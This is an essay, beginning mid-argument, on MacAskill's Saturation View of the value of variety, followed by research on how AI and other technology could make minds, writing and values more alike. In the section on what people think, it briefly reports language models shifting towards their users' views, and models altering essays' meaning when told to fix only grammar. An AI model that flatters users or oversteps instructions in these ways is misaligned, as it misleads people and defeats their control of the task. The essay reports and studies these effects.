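He also describes Big Boring World, which has even more people but less variety, and Small Wild World, where a hundred thousand people have extraordinarily varied lives that are barely worth living. If variety can make up for lower welfare, Small Wild World might be better than Small World, and some people would find that repugnant in a new way. Livermore replies that a small population may not have room for enough variety, but this reply doesn't work for a version with more people. He therefore doesn't claim to have avoided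 every repugnant conclusion.

MacAskill and Livermore reach different results because Livermore assumes that barely good lives can be as varied as excellent ones, while MacAskill's theory rules this out, at least for the kind of variety that matters.

### Low-welfare confinement

MacAskill's assumption, which he calls low-welfare confinement, is that the best possible world of barely good experiences is worth less than the best possible world of better ones. This can hold even if barely good experiences aren't close together on the landscape, as long as the total area they can light is small enough. That could be because they belong to few types, or because they are thinly scattered and have a very short reach.

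One of his defences treats types, distances and reach as parts of a moral theory, not as facts we could discover separately. On this view, because we find the Repugnant Conclusion repugnant, we should conclude that barely good lives have little variety worth having, and draw the landscape to match. This builds the answer into the theory, and Forethought's draft openly describes the structure as motivated by the aim of getting an attractive theory. MacAskill adds that a future of only barely good experiences would seem a terrible loss, because it would contain nothing wonderful. But if Livermore is right that people imagine such a future as monotonous, their reaction isn't good evidence about a version as varied as Big World.

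MacAskill also tries to defend the assumption without relying on its results. Barely positive welfare is a tiny part of the range of welfare, so he expects it to contain only a tiny part of the possible variety. This argument fits badly with his rule that welfare isn't part of a type. If every kind of experience could occur at every level of welfare, confining people to low levels wouldn't remove any kinds.

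His better argument is that some kinds of experience can't be barely good. Riding a bicycle can be almost neutral, but he thinks creative insight, orgasm and a sense of the sublime cannot, and he sees no reason to think that many kinds exist only near zero welfare. It is plausible that a sense of the sublime can't be barely good, but this is less clear for insight, since solving an easy crossword clue may bring a faint version of it. Overall, low-welfare confinement has some independent support, but not enough to show that it is true.

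The rest of the landscape has the same problem. A reader of Forethought's newsletter calls the landscape and the saturation function arbitrary, and nobody has yet proposed a way to measure the distance between awe and affection. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects to the idea that such a landscape can be scored, arguing that variety creates value through discovery, as people work out in their own lives what is worth caring about. That is a good reason for a planner today to be modest, but it concerns only whether variety is useful, not whether it is valuable in itself.

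### Lives or experiences

The view can apply to whole lives or to separate experiences, and MacAskill leans towards experiences, partly to avoid favouring people with unusual lives. This choice also affects the Repugnant Conclusion. Parfit described "roller-coaster" lives, which contain great joy and almost as much suffering, and are barely worth living overall. Such lives can be as varied as excellent ones, so confinement is hard to defend if the theory counts lives. If it counts experiences, the joys in these lives can cover the whole landscape.

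Forethought's draft concludes that the view then implies a roller-coaster version of the Repugnant Conclusion. The formula gives a more complicated result because it also counts suffering. In the nine-cell model, thousands of units of joy spread over the outer types are worth nearly 9. If the world also contains almost as much suffering, all of one corner type, that subtracts nearly 4 and leaves about 5. If the suffering is as varied as the joy, the total is close to zero. Both worlds are worse than one with 60 units of welfare spread over the same outer types and no suffering.

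On a realistic landscape, however, one kind of suffering would cover only a tiny area. A roller-coaster world with endlessly varied joys and monotonous suffering could then come very close to the maximum value and be better than almost any other world. MacAskill doesn't find this repugnant, and he is commissioning research on whether most people do. Someone who thinks severe suffering should weigh heavily may well disagree.

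A comment on Forethought's summary of the draft raises a related objection. If computers can have experiences, engineers could keep designing more complicated experiences, each unlike any before. The value of roller-coaster lives made of such experiences would never saturate, so enough of them could outweigh any amount of bliss. MacAskill's formula prevents this by making the total of all the caps finite, so new kinds of experience must eventually be either close to old ones or worth very little. This answers the objection, but only by assuming that the amount of variety worth having is limited.

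Counting experiences also makes it harder to explain what is wrong with copying people. Suppose eight people each have 7.5 units of welfare. In one world they are specialists, each with a different one of the eight outer types of experience. In the other they are exact copies, each with equal amounts of all eight. Both worlds contain the same amount of each type, so both are worth 7.71. One reader describes such a copied life, full of friendship, art, sport and scholarship, and asks whether a universe of copies would lack anything important.

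MacAskill can reply that one life has room for only a tiny part of a landscape with trillions of trillions of types. But a world of copies who each had a very rich life would still rank higher than he seems to want. Someone who objects to the copying itself needs to count lives. MacAskill mentions, but doesn't develop, a two-stage version that combines experiences into lives and then lives into worlds.

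If happier experiences have a longer reach, greater inequality can be an improvement even when variety stays the same, contrary to Forethought's claim. Suppose types of experience lie along a line, and each experience's intensity falls off linearly over a reach equal to its welfare. Two experiences of the same type add a total intensity of 50 across the line if each has welfare 5, but 82 if one has welfare 1 and the other 9. At low intensities, the unequal pair is better. The view would also no longer approximate the total view in small populations. MacAskill can avoid this by giving all but the barely good experiences the same reach.

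### Long shots

A theory is fanatical if it ranks a gamble with a minuscule chance of success above any guaranteed good outcome, provided that the prize is large enough. The total view is fanatical when people maximise expected value, because it sets no limit on the prize's value. The Saturation View avoids this because it does set a limit. In the nine-cell model, a guaranteed 6 is better than a two-thirds chance of any prize and otherwise nothing, because the prize must be worth less than 9, so the gamble's expected value is less than 6.

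A well-known argument for fanaticism proceeds by small steps. Most people would give up a guaranteed good outcome for a 99.9 per cent chance of ten times as much welfare. After 50,000 such trades, they would have about one chance in five billion trillion of getting anything, yet it seems arbitrary to stop at any particular step. On the Saturation View, there is a reason to stop, because at some point ten times as much welfare means little more than extra copies. In the nine-cell model, if one starts with 60 units in one edge type, the first two trades are worth making and the third is not.

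A reader asks why value should have a ceiling, since a logarithm also gives diminishing returns but can grow without limit. With a logarithm, a large enough prize would again justify any gamble, and the Repugnant Conclusion would return at much larger populations. Forethought's draft answers that there are only so many kinds of experience to realise. This explains why new kinds might run out, but not why the value of repeating each kind has a limit. For that, MacAskill relies on the intuition that no number of copies of one life could be better than a sufficiently rich and varied world. People who lack that intuition have no reason to accept the ceiling except that it avoids fanaticism.

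### What exists elsewhere

An axiology is separable if people unaffected by a choice make no difference to which option is better. The Saturation View is not separable. In the nine-cell model, suppose we can create either 12 units of welfare in the red corner or 8 in the opposite corner. If nobody else exists, the first option is better because it adds 3 units of value, while the second adds 2.67. But if 12 units of red welfare already exist in a distant galaxy, the second option is better because it adds 2.08, while the first adds only 0.43.

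*Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, a critique of a theory that adds up averages, argues that any theory of this kind faces some form of Hudson's objection about the ancient Egyptians. The philosophers Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson proved that, given some standard assumptions, only the total view and other critical-level views are separable. MacAskill therefore thinks that anyone who prefers Variety to Homogeneity has already given up separability, because something adds variety only by differing from what else exists. This is a fair reply to people who share his preference, but for others it is another reason to reject that preference.

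MacAskill also argues that the problem is limited. If two populations don't light any of the same areas, their combined value is the sum of their separate values. When each experience lights only a tiny area, most small populations won't overlap, and copies count almost in full until there are huge numbers of them. Egyptians and aliens would then affect our choices only if their experiences were extremely numerous and very similar to the ones we could create. He compares the total view to Newton's physics, which works well except in extreme conditions.

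These replies leave a practical difficulty. Another reader points out that we know very little about distant galaxies, so we can't tell how much our own experiences are worth. Tarsney and Thomas (2024) note that separability is crucial to deciding how much the survival of civilisation matters compared with the welfare of people alive now. On the Saturation View, the importance of survival depends partly on whether our descendants' experiences would resemble those of aliens we may never detect.

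The view can also give a trivial pleasure priority over a great one. A reader imagines a world where nobody has eaten anything like an M&M, but countless people have enjoyed a certain kind of perfect bliss. Giving one person an M&M could then be better than giving that bliss to many more people who are now miserable. MacAskill accepts that near the ceiling even a very large benefit may not outweigh a small loss to someone badly off, but he would keep the usual priorities wherever there is room for more value. So the M&M case is possible in principle, but only after an astronomical amount of similar bliss.

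MacAskill also offers a speculative defence that builds on Parfit's view that psychological continuity is what matters in survival. MacAskill suggests that this continuity may not need a causal link, in which case a distant person psychologically just like you would be, in a sense, a continuation of you. Few people expect separability within a life, so perhaps we shouldn't expect it among such people either. But this would imply that your death mattered less if you had a duplicate in another galaxy, and many readers will find that harder to accept than a monoculture.

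### Infinite worlds

On the total view, a universe with infinitely many happy people has infinite value, so saving a life or causing a famine makes no difference to the total. If it also has infinitely many miserable people, the total is undefined. The Saturation View gives every such universe a finite value. On this view, adding a few people of a very different kind to an infinite universe of identical lives is an improvement. The universe's value also doesn't depend on where people live, whereas on some rival theories, moving happy planets closer together can make the universe better.

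This works only if some possible kinds of experience do not yet exist. A reader objects that a sufficiently varied infinite universe would already contain every kind of experience infinitely many times, so nothing we did could add value. Forethought concedes in its draft that we may live in such a universe. Bostrom argues that if the universe is infinite, random physical processes will almost certainly produce every possible human brain state somewhere, whatever we do.

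Bostrom uses this as an argument against Unification, because if identical experiences counted only once, we could never cause any pain or pleasure in an infinite universe. The simplest form of the Saturation View has nearly the same result, since we could still cause pain and pleasure, but neither would change the value of the world. One of the draft's own examples against the total view also applies to this form. Infinitely many people with a welfare of 2 would be no better than infinitely many of the same types with a welfare of 1, if their reach were the same.

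MacAskill's preferred solution is to measure intensity with hyperreal numbers, which include infinite and infinitely small quantities. A region with infinite intensity can then always become infinitesimally more intense, so the view still ranks an extra happy life as an improvement. But murder in such a universe would be only infinitesimally bad. In practice, people who give any chance to the universe being unsaturated could act as if it were, even without evidence, because a real difference in value outweighs an infinitesimal one even when the real difference is unlikely.

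### Varied suffering

MacAskill considers suffering the most serious difficulty for his view. He describes a Diverse Hell, where each person suffers a distinctive torture, and a Uniform Hell, where the same number of people are exact copies of the worst-off person in Diverse Hell. On the symmetrical version of the view, variety makes suffering worse, just as it makes happiness better. In the symmetrical nine-cell model, 600 units of suffering of one edge type are therefore less bad (−5.94) than 60 units spread over the outer types (−7.71).

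MacAskill has a weak intuition that Diverse Hell is worse. He notes that traditional hells, from Dante's to the Buddhist Naraka, usually have many kinds of punishment. But this may be because the punishments fit different sins. And for Sisyphus, who must roll a boulder up a hill forever, the repetition is part of the horror. Baum and Owe suggest that the existence of a type of pain may itself be bad, which would be a reason to prefer one type of agony to three. They add that people aren't used to thinking about the variety of bad things, and that their intuitions here feel less reliable than usual.

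Livermore rejects the symmetry. If all variety of experience were good, replacing someone's good but common life with an unusual kind of misery could improve the world, which he thinks no theory should allow. He therefore values variety only among good experiences. He argues that suffering should count the same whether it is common or rare, so that adding another suffering person always makes things worse, even if that person is a copy. Critics of Bramble have called a similar asymmetry between pleasure and pain ad hoc. Livermore replies that symmetry needs a justification too, since happiness and suffering are very different.

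Treating suffering symmetrically creates what Forethought's draft calls the "cheap suffering" problem. Suppose the nine-cell world already contains 4 million units of suffering of one corner type and no happy lives. Doubling the suffering lowers the world's value by only 0.000002, while adding one life with a welfare of 0.001 raises it by about 0.001. On this view, doing both is therefore better than doing neither, even though the new victims suffer as much as the earlier ones.

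After readers objected to the ranking of the two hells, MacAskill suggested that all bad experiences could belong to a single type that covers the whole landscape. Diverse Hell would then be no worse than a Uniform Hell with the same amount of suffering. But every kind of suffering would share one limit, which worsens the problem that added suffering counts for little when there is already a lot of it. In the nine-cell model, if there are already 60 units of suffering of one corner type, adding 60 of the opposite corner type normally lowers the value by 2.84, but by only 0.55 if all suffering is a single type.

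Another option is to keep the limit on good experiences but add up suffering without a limit, as Livermore's view implies. Additional suffering then always counts in full, but fanaticism returns. MacAskill points out that a billion galaxies of certain suffering could be better than a billion billion galaxies of bliss with an almost infinitely small chance of enough slightly bad lives. Limiting how much suffering can count, but setting that limit much higher than the one for happiness, avoids this. Some hells would then be so bad that no amount of happiness could make up for them, and MacAskill isn't sure whether that is a problem.

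He argues that any theory with a limit on how bad things can get will have some version of the cheap suffering problem when combined with maximising expected value. Suppose you think the universe is equally likely to be empty or to already contain enormous suffering. You can do something that will create one barely happy life if it is empty, but a trillion tortured lives if it isn't. If the existing suffering would already be close enough to the limit, you should go ahead under such a theory.

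So the problem isn't special to theories that reward variety, but the recommendation is no easier to accept. MacAskill would make saturation slow and the limit astronomically low, so that suffering could count for little only among vast numbers of near-copies, where he thinks our intuitions may be unreliable. But on his view a monoculture also starts to lose value at those numbers, so he would need to explain why we should trust our intuitions about monocultures and not those about suffering.

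## How technology could make species, minds and values more alike

A theory that gives less value to near-copies matters in practice only if someone might one day make vast numbers of them. This could happen even if nobody wanted a uniform world. Competition could favour a few kinds of mind, a small group could take control of the future, or free people could all choose the same life. Millions of people also use the same AI systems, which may be making what people write, think and want more alike. Researchers have begun to measure this effect.

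### Copying the most productive minds

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) describes how competition could make minds more alike. He assumes that engineers learn to scan a human brain and run a working model of it on a computer. This model, which he calls an em (short for emulation), has the memories and habits of the person scanned and is easy to copy. An employer who needs a million lawyers can train one excellent lawyer and copy her a million times. The employer then has little reason to hire the second-best lawyer, because copying the best one costs no more.

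Hanson calls all the copies of one person a clan, and expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans. Their members would be about as exceptional as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic champions, and they would discriminate against members of rarer clans. Each clan might have billions or even trillions of members, according to the Reason review *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*. Competition would push nearly all wages down to within about four times the cost of the hardware, so a clan that worked less well than its rivals would struggle to cover its costs.

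If each clan counts as one type and all 1,000 are the same size, the effective number of types in this population is 1,000. Today's figure is about eight billion if every person counts as a type. The number would be much lower if the clans were unequal in size. If one clan made up half the population, for example, the order-2 Hill number would be below 4 however many other clans there were. These counts exaggerate the loss, because copies start to diverge as soon as they have different experiences. But Hanson expects most ems to be temporary copies that do one task, often for about an hour, and then end or retire, so they would have little time to become different people.

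A critic writing for Econlib (2016) thinks Hanson underestimates how far selection would go, and asks why employers who can copy anyone wouldn't mostly copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. Hanson already expects ems to work perhaps 12 hours a day, so the two disagree mainly about how much of life besides work would survive.

Hanson's scenario requires cheap emulation, lightly regulated competitive markets, and emulations that arrive before other kinds of AI can do most human work. The last condition now looks doubtful, since AI has advanced much faster than brain emulation. But the economic argument also applies to other kinds of AI, because companies can already copy a trained system as often as they like. If these systems can have experiences, competition could leave the world with even fewer kinds of mind. Governments could prevent this by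 limiting copying, though Hanson thinks they would need strong global coordination and a lot of surveillance.

### Power in a few hands

AI could also concentrate power among people who hold only a few value systems. Forethought considers three ways this could happen. The most extreme is a coup by a group inside an AI company or a government. Alternatively, automation could shift income from workers to the much smaller number of people who own capital, or one country could come to dominate the rest, leaving power with its citizens or its rulers.

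None of these would make the world uniform unless the group also kept its power permanently, its members wanted much the same things, and they cared how everyone else lived. Rulers who wanted only luxury and flattery might leave everyone else as varied as before. Copied minds would make lasting control easier. Hanson thinks strong central rule would be more feasible among ems (emulated human minds), partly because a ruler could fill positions of trust with copies of himself.

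### Free people who choose the same life

Uniformity could also arise without any ruler or competition for work. In his responses to readers, MacAskill imagines many future beings who each try to make their own life as good as possible and all settle on the same best life. Each choice makes sense for the being making it, but together the choices could produce a world with far too little variety.

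MacAskill suggests that variety could then be a moral public good, which Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* defines as something that many people want to exist for moral reasons. Suppose 1,000 people can each have the best kind of life, with a welfare of 10, or any of 999 other kinds, with a welfare of 9. Each person also values every additional kind of life in the world at 0.01. If everyone starts with the best life, anyone who switches alone gives up 1 and gains 0.01, so nobody switches. But if 999 people switch, each to a different kind, each gives up 1 and gains 9.99. They would all prefer this outcome, but they can reach it only through an agreement, because each would do better still by keeping the best life while the others switched.

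This route requires one kind of life to be best for nearly everyone. People's temperaments and talents currently differ too much for that, but this would be less of an obstacle if they could redesign their own minds. The remedy depends on people caring at least a little about variety, because otherwise they would have no reason to make the agreement.

Coordination can also reduce variety. In one of Forethought's examples, ten people from ten different nations each care most about making copies of themselves. They value their own nation's glory 80 per cent as much, and hedonium (matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible) 11 per cent as much. Since all ten value hedonium, a unit of resources spent on it is worth 1.1 to the group, against 1 for copies of one person and 0.8 for one nation's glory. The best deal for all of them is therefore to spend everything on hedonium, which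 is uniform, even though their strongest preferences differ.

### Why shared AI systems might narrow thought

The routes described so far depend on hypothetical technology or events, but over a billion people already use language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025), a review of research on these models' effects, explains why this might make people more alike. Prediction favours common continuations over rare ones, and the training text overrepresents wealthy, English-speaking societies. Further training to make models helpful tends to reduce the variety of their answers. People then absorb patterns from the models' answers, and developers train new models on the resulting text.

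Using models from several companies may protect against uniformity less than it seems to. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, gave the same open-ended tasks to 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. On a task that asked for unusual uses for everyday objects, the average distance in meaning between answers from different providers' models fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. On 100 requests drawn from real conversations, the distance fell only from about 0.34 to 0.32. Some of the early variety may have come from weak models giving odd answers, and losing that variety would matter little.

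Similar answers from AI models don't necessarily make people more alike. A person can reject a suggestion, use it in an essay without believing it, or believe it only briefly. Evidence about what people produce with AI therefore has to be kept separate from evidence about their opinions and preferences.

### What people write and make

The clearest evidence that technology makes minds more alike comes from studies of people's ideas. Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, combined 28 studies with 8,214 participants. People working with AI produced ideas that were 0.27 standard deviations more creative than those of people working alone, but 0.86 standard deviations less diverse as a group. The diversity estimate is large, but it comes from only six results and 1,017 participants, mostly using models that are now old.

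One of those results comes from a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser, in which 293 people wrote short stories. Stories by people who received AI ideas were more alike, scoring 0.7 to 0.9 points higher on a similarity scale where unaided stories averaged 90. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) repeats the experiment with ideas from AI systems playing a variety of characters. Similarity didn't rise across the 97 stories, and the estimates were precise enough to make an increase as large as the original one unlikely.

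Other experiments suggest that the effect depends on how people use AI. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) reports that changing the instructions to the same model could make student essays more diverse instead of less. In a preregistered study of metaphors, *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), AI reduced collective diversity mainly when it supplied the ideas. When people thought of the metaphors themselves and used AI only later, most of the benefit of differences between people remained.

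Researchers can test this more precisely with computer code, because they can measure its wording separately from its method. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) examined 61,565 programs submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, a website where people compete to solve the same problem. Many programs include an arbitrary number called a random seed, which lets other people reproduce the results. Programmers have long favoured 42, a joke from a Douglas Adams novel. About 42 per cent of programs with a seed used it when ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and 92 per cent did by May 2026.

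The programs' wording also became more alike after ChatGPT's release, but Burtch found no significant change in how varied their methods were. He suggests that programmers choose the method themselves and leave details such as variable names to the AI, so only the details become more alike. This would also explain the metaphor results. But as AI improves, people may also let it choose the method, and methods could then become more alike too.

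Burtch's evidence that methods stayed diverse is also weaker than his evidence that wording converged. His margin of error is wide enough that methods may have converged as fast as wording did. In contests where more programs seemed to be AI-written, methods were somewhat more alike, though the association was only about half as strong as for wording.

Two large studies of scientific papers had different results. In *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) analysed all 14,262 papers from the main conference on human-computer interaction between 1982 and 2026, and found that vocabulary became more varied. Papers shared more phrases with each other from 2021, but this began before their writers could have used ChatGPT, and the level was back to normal by 2026.

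The other study covers 41.3 million papers and looks at topics instead of words. The University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* reports that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't, but that AI adoption shrinks the range of topics studied by 4.63 per cent. Scientists chose whether to use AI, so part of the difference may reflect who adopts it. The two results are compatible, since a field can describe fewer topics in more varied words.

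Few studies have checked whether the narrowing lasts, and Sourati and colleagues say that research following users over long periods is still lacking. In *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024), 61 college students did creative tasks over five days, some of them with ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users' ideas became more alike and remained so when they worked without it on the seventh day and again a month later, but their gain in creativity disappeared. This suggests that people can pick up a model's habits, though the experiment was small and used an early version of ChatGPT.

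### What people think

AI can change the opinion an essay expresses without changing the writer's mind. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them, chosen at random, use a language model. The share of essays that took a neutral position was 69 per cent higher among those who relied on it heavily. But participants chose how much to use the model, and those without a firm opinion may have relied on it more.

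A second part of the study avoids this problem. Abdulhai and colleagues had three models revise 86 student essays from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, using the same expert feedback the students had received. The students' revisions changed the meaning a little, in various directions. The models changed it more and mostly in the same direction, even when told to correct only the grammar.

Conversations can also affect what people believe. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), 4,088 conversations with language models shifted participants' views on a wide range of topics. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) reports that spoken conversations changed opinions even when the model had no instructions to persuade. Yet *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) found that chatting with a standard model moved people's opinions by only 0.12 points on a rating scale, which was not statistically significant. The models shifted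 much more, towards the views of the people they were talking to.

Opinions can shift without becoming more alike. Suppose two people stand at −2 and 2 on some issue. If a chatbot moves both up by 1, they are still 4 apart. If it instead moves each of them halfway towards 1, they end up at −0.5 and 1.5, only 2 apart. The average rises in both cases, so a higher average doesn't show whether their views have converged. To find that out, researchers have to measure how far apart people are before and after they use the chatbot.

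### What people want

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) reports an experiment in which 200 American adults advised people facing real dilemmas. Before writing their advice, participants either discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes or read a fixed text written by AI. Although the models were instructed not to recommend anything, people who chatted gave personal goals such as achievement more weight relative to social goals than people who only read did, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations.

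The shift had almost disappeared by the next task, which participants did without AI. All three models pushed people in the same direction, but Rahman and colleagues found no sign that people's rankings of values became more alike. Immediately after the conversations, the rankings were slightly more varied than in the comparison group. Later, people did become more similar in how strongly they favoured some values over others. The comparison group also read AI text, so the experiment can't show what effect that text had by itself.

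AI could also narrow what people get without changing what they want, by choosing for them. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, had an AI agent choose between pairs of Facebook pages that 1,000 users already followed. It favoured popular pages, though only slightly, and less so when it had a description of the user. In a second study, 348 people chose films, books or podcasts from lists of 150, and AI agents then chose from the same lists on their behalf. A generic agent knew nothing about the person, while a personalised one had a summary of their past conversations with ChatGPT. Compared with people's own choices, the agents' choices differed as follows, in standard deviations:

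| | Generic agent | Personalised agent |
|---|---|---|
| How unusual the choices were | −2.20 | +0.74 |
| Variety of topics within one person's choices | +0.29 | No clear difference |
| Variety of psychological appeal within one person's choices | +0.29 | −0.18 |

If everyone used the generic agent, they would all get much the same popular films, but each person would see a slightly wider mix. The personalised agent kept people different from one another but gave each of them a narrower range of experience. Which agent leaves more diversity therefore depends on whether we measure the differences between people or the variety within each person's life.

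These results show what agents choose, but not that anyone's taste changed. The second study found some evidence of resistance, because when people chose for themselves, it made almost no difference whether ChatGPT or chance had ordered the list. For now, there is good evidence that AI can make people's work more alike, mixed evidence about whether it changes their opinions, and little evidence that it makes their preferences converge.

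### Species, ecosystems and languages

Older technologies have been reducing other kinds of diversity for centuries. In October 2025 the Red List of the International Union for Conservation of Nature classed about 48,600 of the 172,600 species it had assessed, or 28 per cent, as threatened with extinction. Biologists have assessed only a small and unrepresentative sample of species, which covers birds and mammals far better than insects. In 2019 IPBES, the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, estimated that about a million of some eight million animal and plant species were threatened. Roughly half of that million are insects, based on a tentative guess that 10 per cent of insect species are at risk. Biologists have recorded only about 900 extinctions since 1500, though many species must have died out before anyone described them.

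It is less clear that ecosystems are becoming more alike. In *The global human impact on biodiversity*, published in 2025, Keck and colleagues combined 2,133 studies covering nearly 100,000 sites. Places under human pressure had almost 20 per cent fewer species on average than comparable undisturbed places, and a different mix of species. But Keck and colleagues found no general tendency for the disturbed places to resemble one another more. Some kinds of pressure made them more alike and others made them less alike, and the result also depended on the size of the area compared.

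Languages are in greater danger than species. Ethnologue, a catalogue of the world's languages, counted a little over 7,000 living languages in 2025 and classed about 44 per cent as endangered. Bromham and colleagues estimated in 2022 that without intervention the rate of loss could triple within 40 years, to at least one language a month. The forecast is uncertain because it depends on whether parents keep teaching their children the language, which schools and governments can influence. The counts depend on where linguists draw the line between a language and a dialect.

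### Reasons to expect lasting pluralism

Leibo and colleagues argue in a 2025 paper that people will continue to hold different values. They compare social and technological progress to sewing a "polychrome quilt", a patchwork of many colours that keeps growing. They think much work on AI is based on the assumption that rational people who talked for long enough under ideal conditions would agree on a single ethics, and they see no good reason to believe this. In their view, societies hold together because people learn conventions for living with disagreement, and these conventions vary between communities and keep changing. They recommend that communities adapt AI systems to their own norms and that many separate institutions share control of them.

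Leibo and colleagues doubt that argument will bring people to agree, and the long history of moral disagreement supports them, but most routes to uniformity don't depend on argument. Hanson's clans would dominate because they worked well, and a group that seized power wouldn't need to persuade anybody. Even MacAskill's free choosers could all live the same kind of life while still disagreeing about ethics. Leibo and colleagues recommend ways of sharing control that would make a seizure of power harder, but they don't predict that these will be adopted.

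Technology can also remove old reasons to be alike. People often give up a minority language because they need a common one for work. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* reports that people who spoke English as a second language produced a more diverse set of metaphors than native speakers did, and an even more diverse set when they wrote in their first language. It therefore suggests letting such writers use AI in their own language, since AI can translate the results. If translation becomes good enough, speaking a small language may disadvantage people much less than it does now.

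Digital technology could create ways of life that no human has had. Hanson expects some ems to think a thousand times faster than people and others a thousand times slower, and both could live in virtual worlds with few physical limits. A population descended from a thousand people could therefore have experiences that today's eight billion people cannot. Engineers might also build minds that resemble no human or animal. But if one design does the available work most cheaply, other kinds of mind will exist only if somebody is willing to pay for them.

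## When a uniform future would count as a catastrophe

Suppose nobody pays for other kinds of mind, and a civilisation fills all the space it can reach with copies of a single happy one. To decide whether that would be an existential catastrophe, we can ask four questions in order:

1. What would the future lack: variety, welfare or both?
2. Would the lack be permanent?
3. What share of the value that people could have achieved would be missing?
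4. How large does that share have to be before the future counts as a catastrophe?

Someone who thinks variety has no value in itself can stop at the first question, as long as everyone is happy. If the civilisation could change course later and probably would, we can stop at the second question.

Whether a uniform future counts as a catastrophe can depend on the baseline. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, compares futures with the "best feasible future", which ranks at the 99.99th percentile of how well he thinks things could go. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential risk and existential hope*, define existential risk in terms of expected value, the average value of possible futures weighted by their probabilities. MacAskill thinks that if we survive this century, we should expect a future less than 10 per cent as good as the best feasible one. If the figure were 10 per cent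 and a monoculture achieved 8 per cent, the monoculture would fall 92 per cent short of the best feasible future but be only a fifth worse than the future we should expect.

Philosophers also disagree about how much value must be lost for a future to count as an existential catastrophe. Some define it as the loss of most of the future's possible value, which means more than half. MacAskill reserves the term for a near-total loss. He calls a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best feasible one, so a future can fail to be mostly great without being an existential catastrophe in his sense.

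### A happy monoculture

The simplest case is a permanent monoculture of whichever life yields the most welfare from the available resources. It lacks variety and nothing else. The answer to the third question then depends on how much someone values variety:

| View | Share of value missing |
|---|---|
| Total view | None |
| Total view with diversity as a tie-breaker | None |
| Diversity has 5 per cent of the weight | At most 5 per cent |
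| Nine-cell version of the Saturation View | More than a third |
| Saturation View where each type reaches a tiny part of the landscape | Nearly all, if the future is large enough |

On the total view, the monoculture is the best feasible future. A tie-breaker in favor of variety changes this only if some varied future has exactly as much welfare, and even then the difference in value is too small to count as a share of the total.

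The 5 per cent comes from scoring welfare and diversity from 0 to 100 each and weighting them at 95 and 5 per cent. The monoculture scores 95. A varied future scores 100 only if variety doesn't reduce welfare. If variety reduces welfare by 3 per cent, the varied future scores 97.15 and the monoculture falls about 2.2 per cent short of it. The loss could exceed half only if diversity had more than half the total weight. Baum and Owe suspect that diversity is a weak value compared with others, so someone who agrees with them about the space capsule can think a monoculture would be worse than a varied future and still deny that it would be a catastrophe.

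If we multiplied welfare by diversity instead of adding them, a future with all the possible welfare but 1 per cent of the possible diversity would have only 1 per cent of the possible value. But if exact copies have no diversity at all, multiplying also implies that two happy copies, or even a billion, are worth nothing, which few people would accept. In his responses to readers, MacAskill says that two blissful clones are a lot better than one.

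The Saturation View avoids that consequence because a second copy adds almost as much value as the first. In the nine-cell model, copies of an edge type are always worth less than 6 out of a possible 9, so more than a third of the value is missing. If the best life is of a corner type, its copies affect only four cells and are worth less than 4, so more than 55 per cent is missing. With a threshold of half, copies of a corner life would be a catastrophe and copies of an edge life would not, though nothing about the lives themselves explains the difference. The nine-cell model is therefore a poor guide to how much we could lose, although it illustrates well how the theory works.

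MacAskill thinks that on a realistic landscape each type would reach only a tiny part of the whole. If that part is one trillionth, no number of copies can be worth more than a trillionth of the maximum. A monoculture would then be a near-total loss compared with a fully lit landscape, but a fully lit landscape may be far beyond what any civilisation could achieve.

### How many copies it takes

On the Saturation View, whether a monoculture loses any value depends on how many lives the future contains. In Forethought's draft, MacAskill describes a case in which one type needs trillions of trillions of trillions of copies to get more than halfway to its limit.

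A rough model can combine that figure with his trillions of trillions of types. Suppose there are 10²⁴ separate kinds of life, and that lives of one kind count in full until there are 10³⁶ of them, after which more add nothing. *Beyond Existential Risk* puts the number of star systems we could reach at roughly 10²². If everyone lives for 100 years and all the lives are about equally good, the model gives these losses, compared with spreading the same number of lives over every kind:

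| Future | Number of lives | Missing if all are copies | Missing if they cover a thousandth of the kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten billion people on Earth for a billion years | 10¹⁷ | Nothing | Nothing |
| Ten billion people at every reachable star for ten billion years | 10⁴⁰ | 99.99 per cent | Nothing |
| A far larger number of digital minds | 10⁵⁸ | Almost everything | 90 per cent |

A civilisation that stayed on Earth would lose nothing by copying one life, because it could never produce enough copies to reach the limit beyond which more lives of the same kind add no value. Once the number of lives exceeds twice that limit, a monoculture loses more than half the achievable value, which counts as a catastrophe on the broader definition.

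The limit of 10³⁶ is only an illustration. If copies stopped adding value after ten billion, a monoculture on Earth would have only one ten-millionth of the achievable value. Nobody has evidence about where the limit lies. People's reactions to a world of copies aren't evidence either, because nobody can picture the difference between ten billion lives and 10³⁶.

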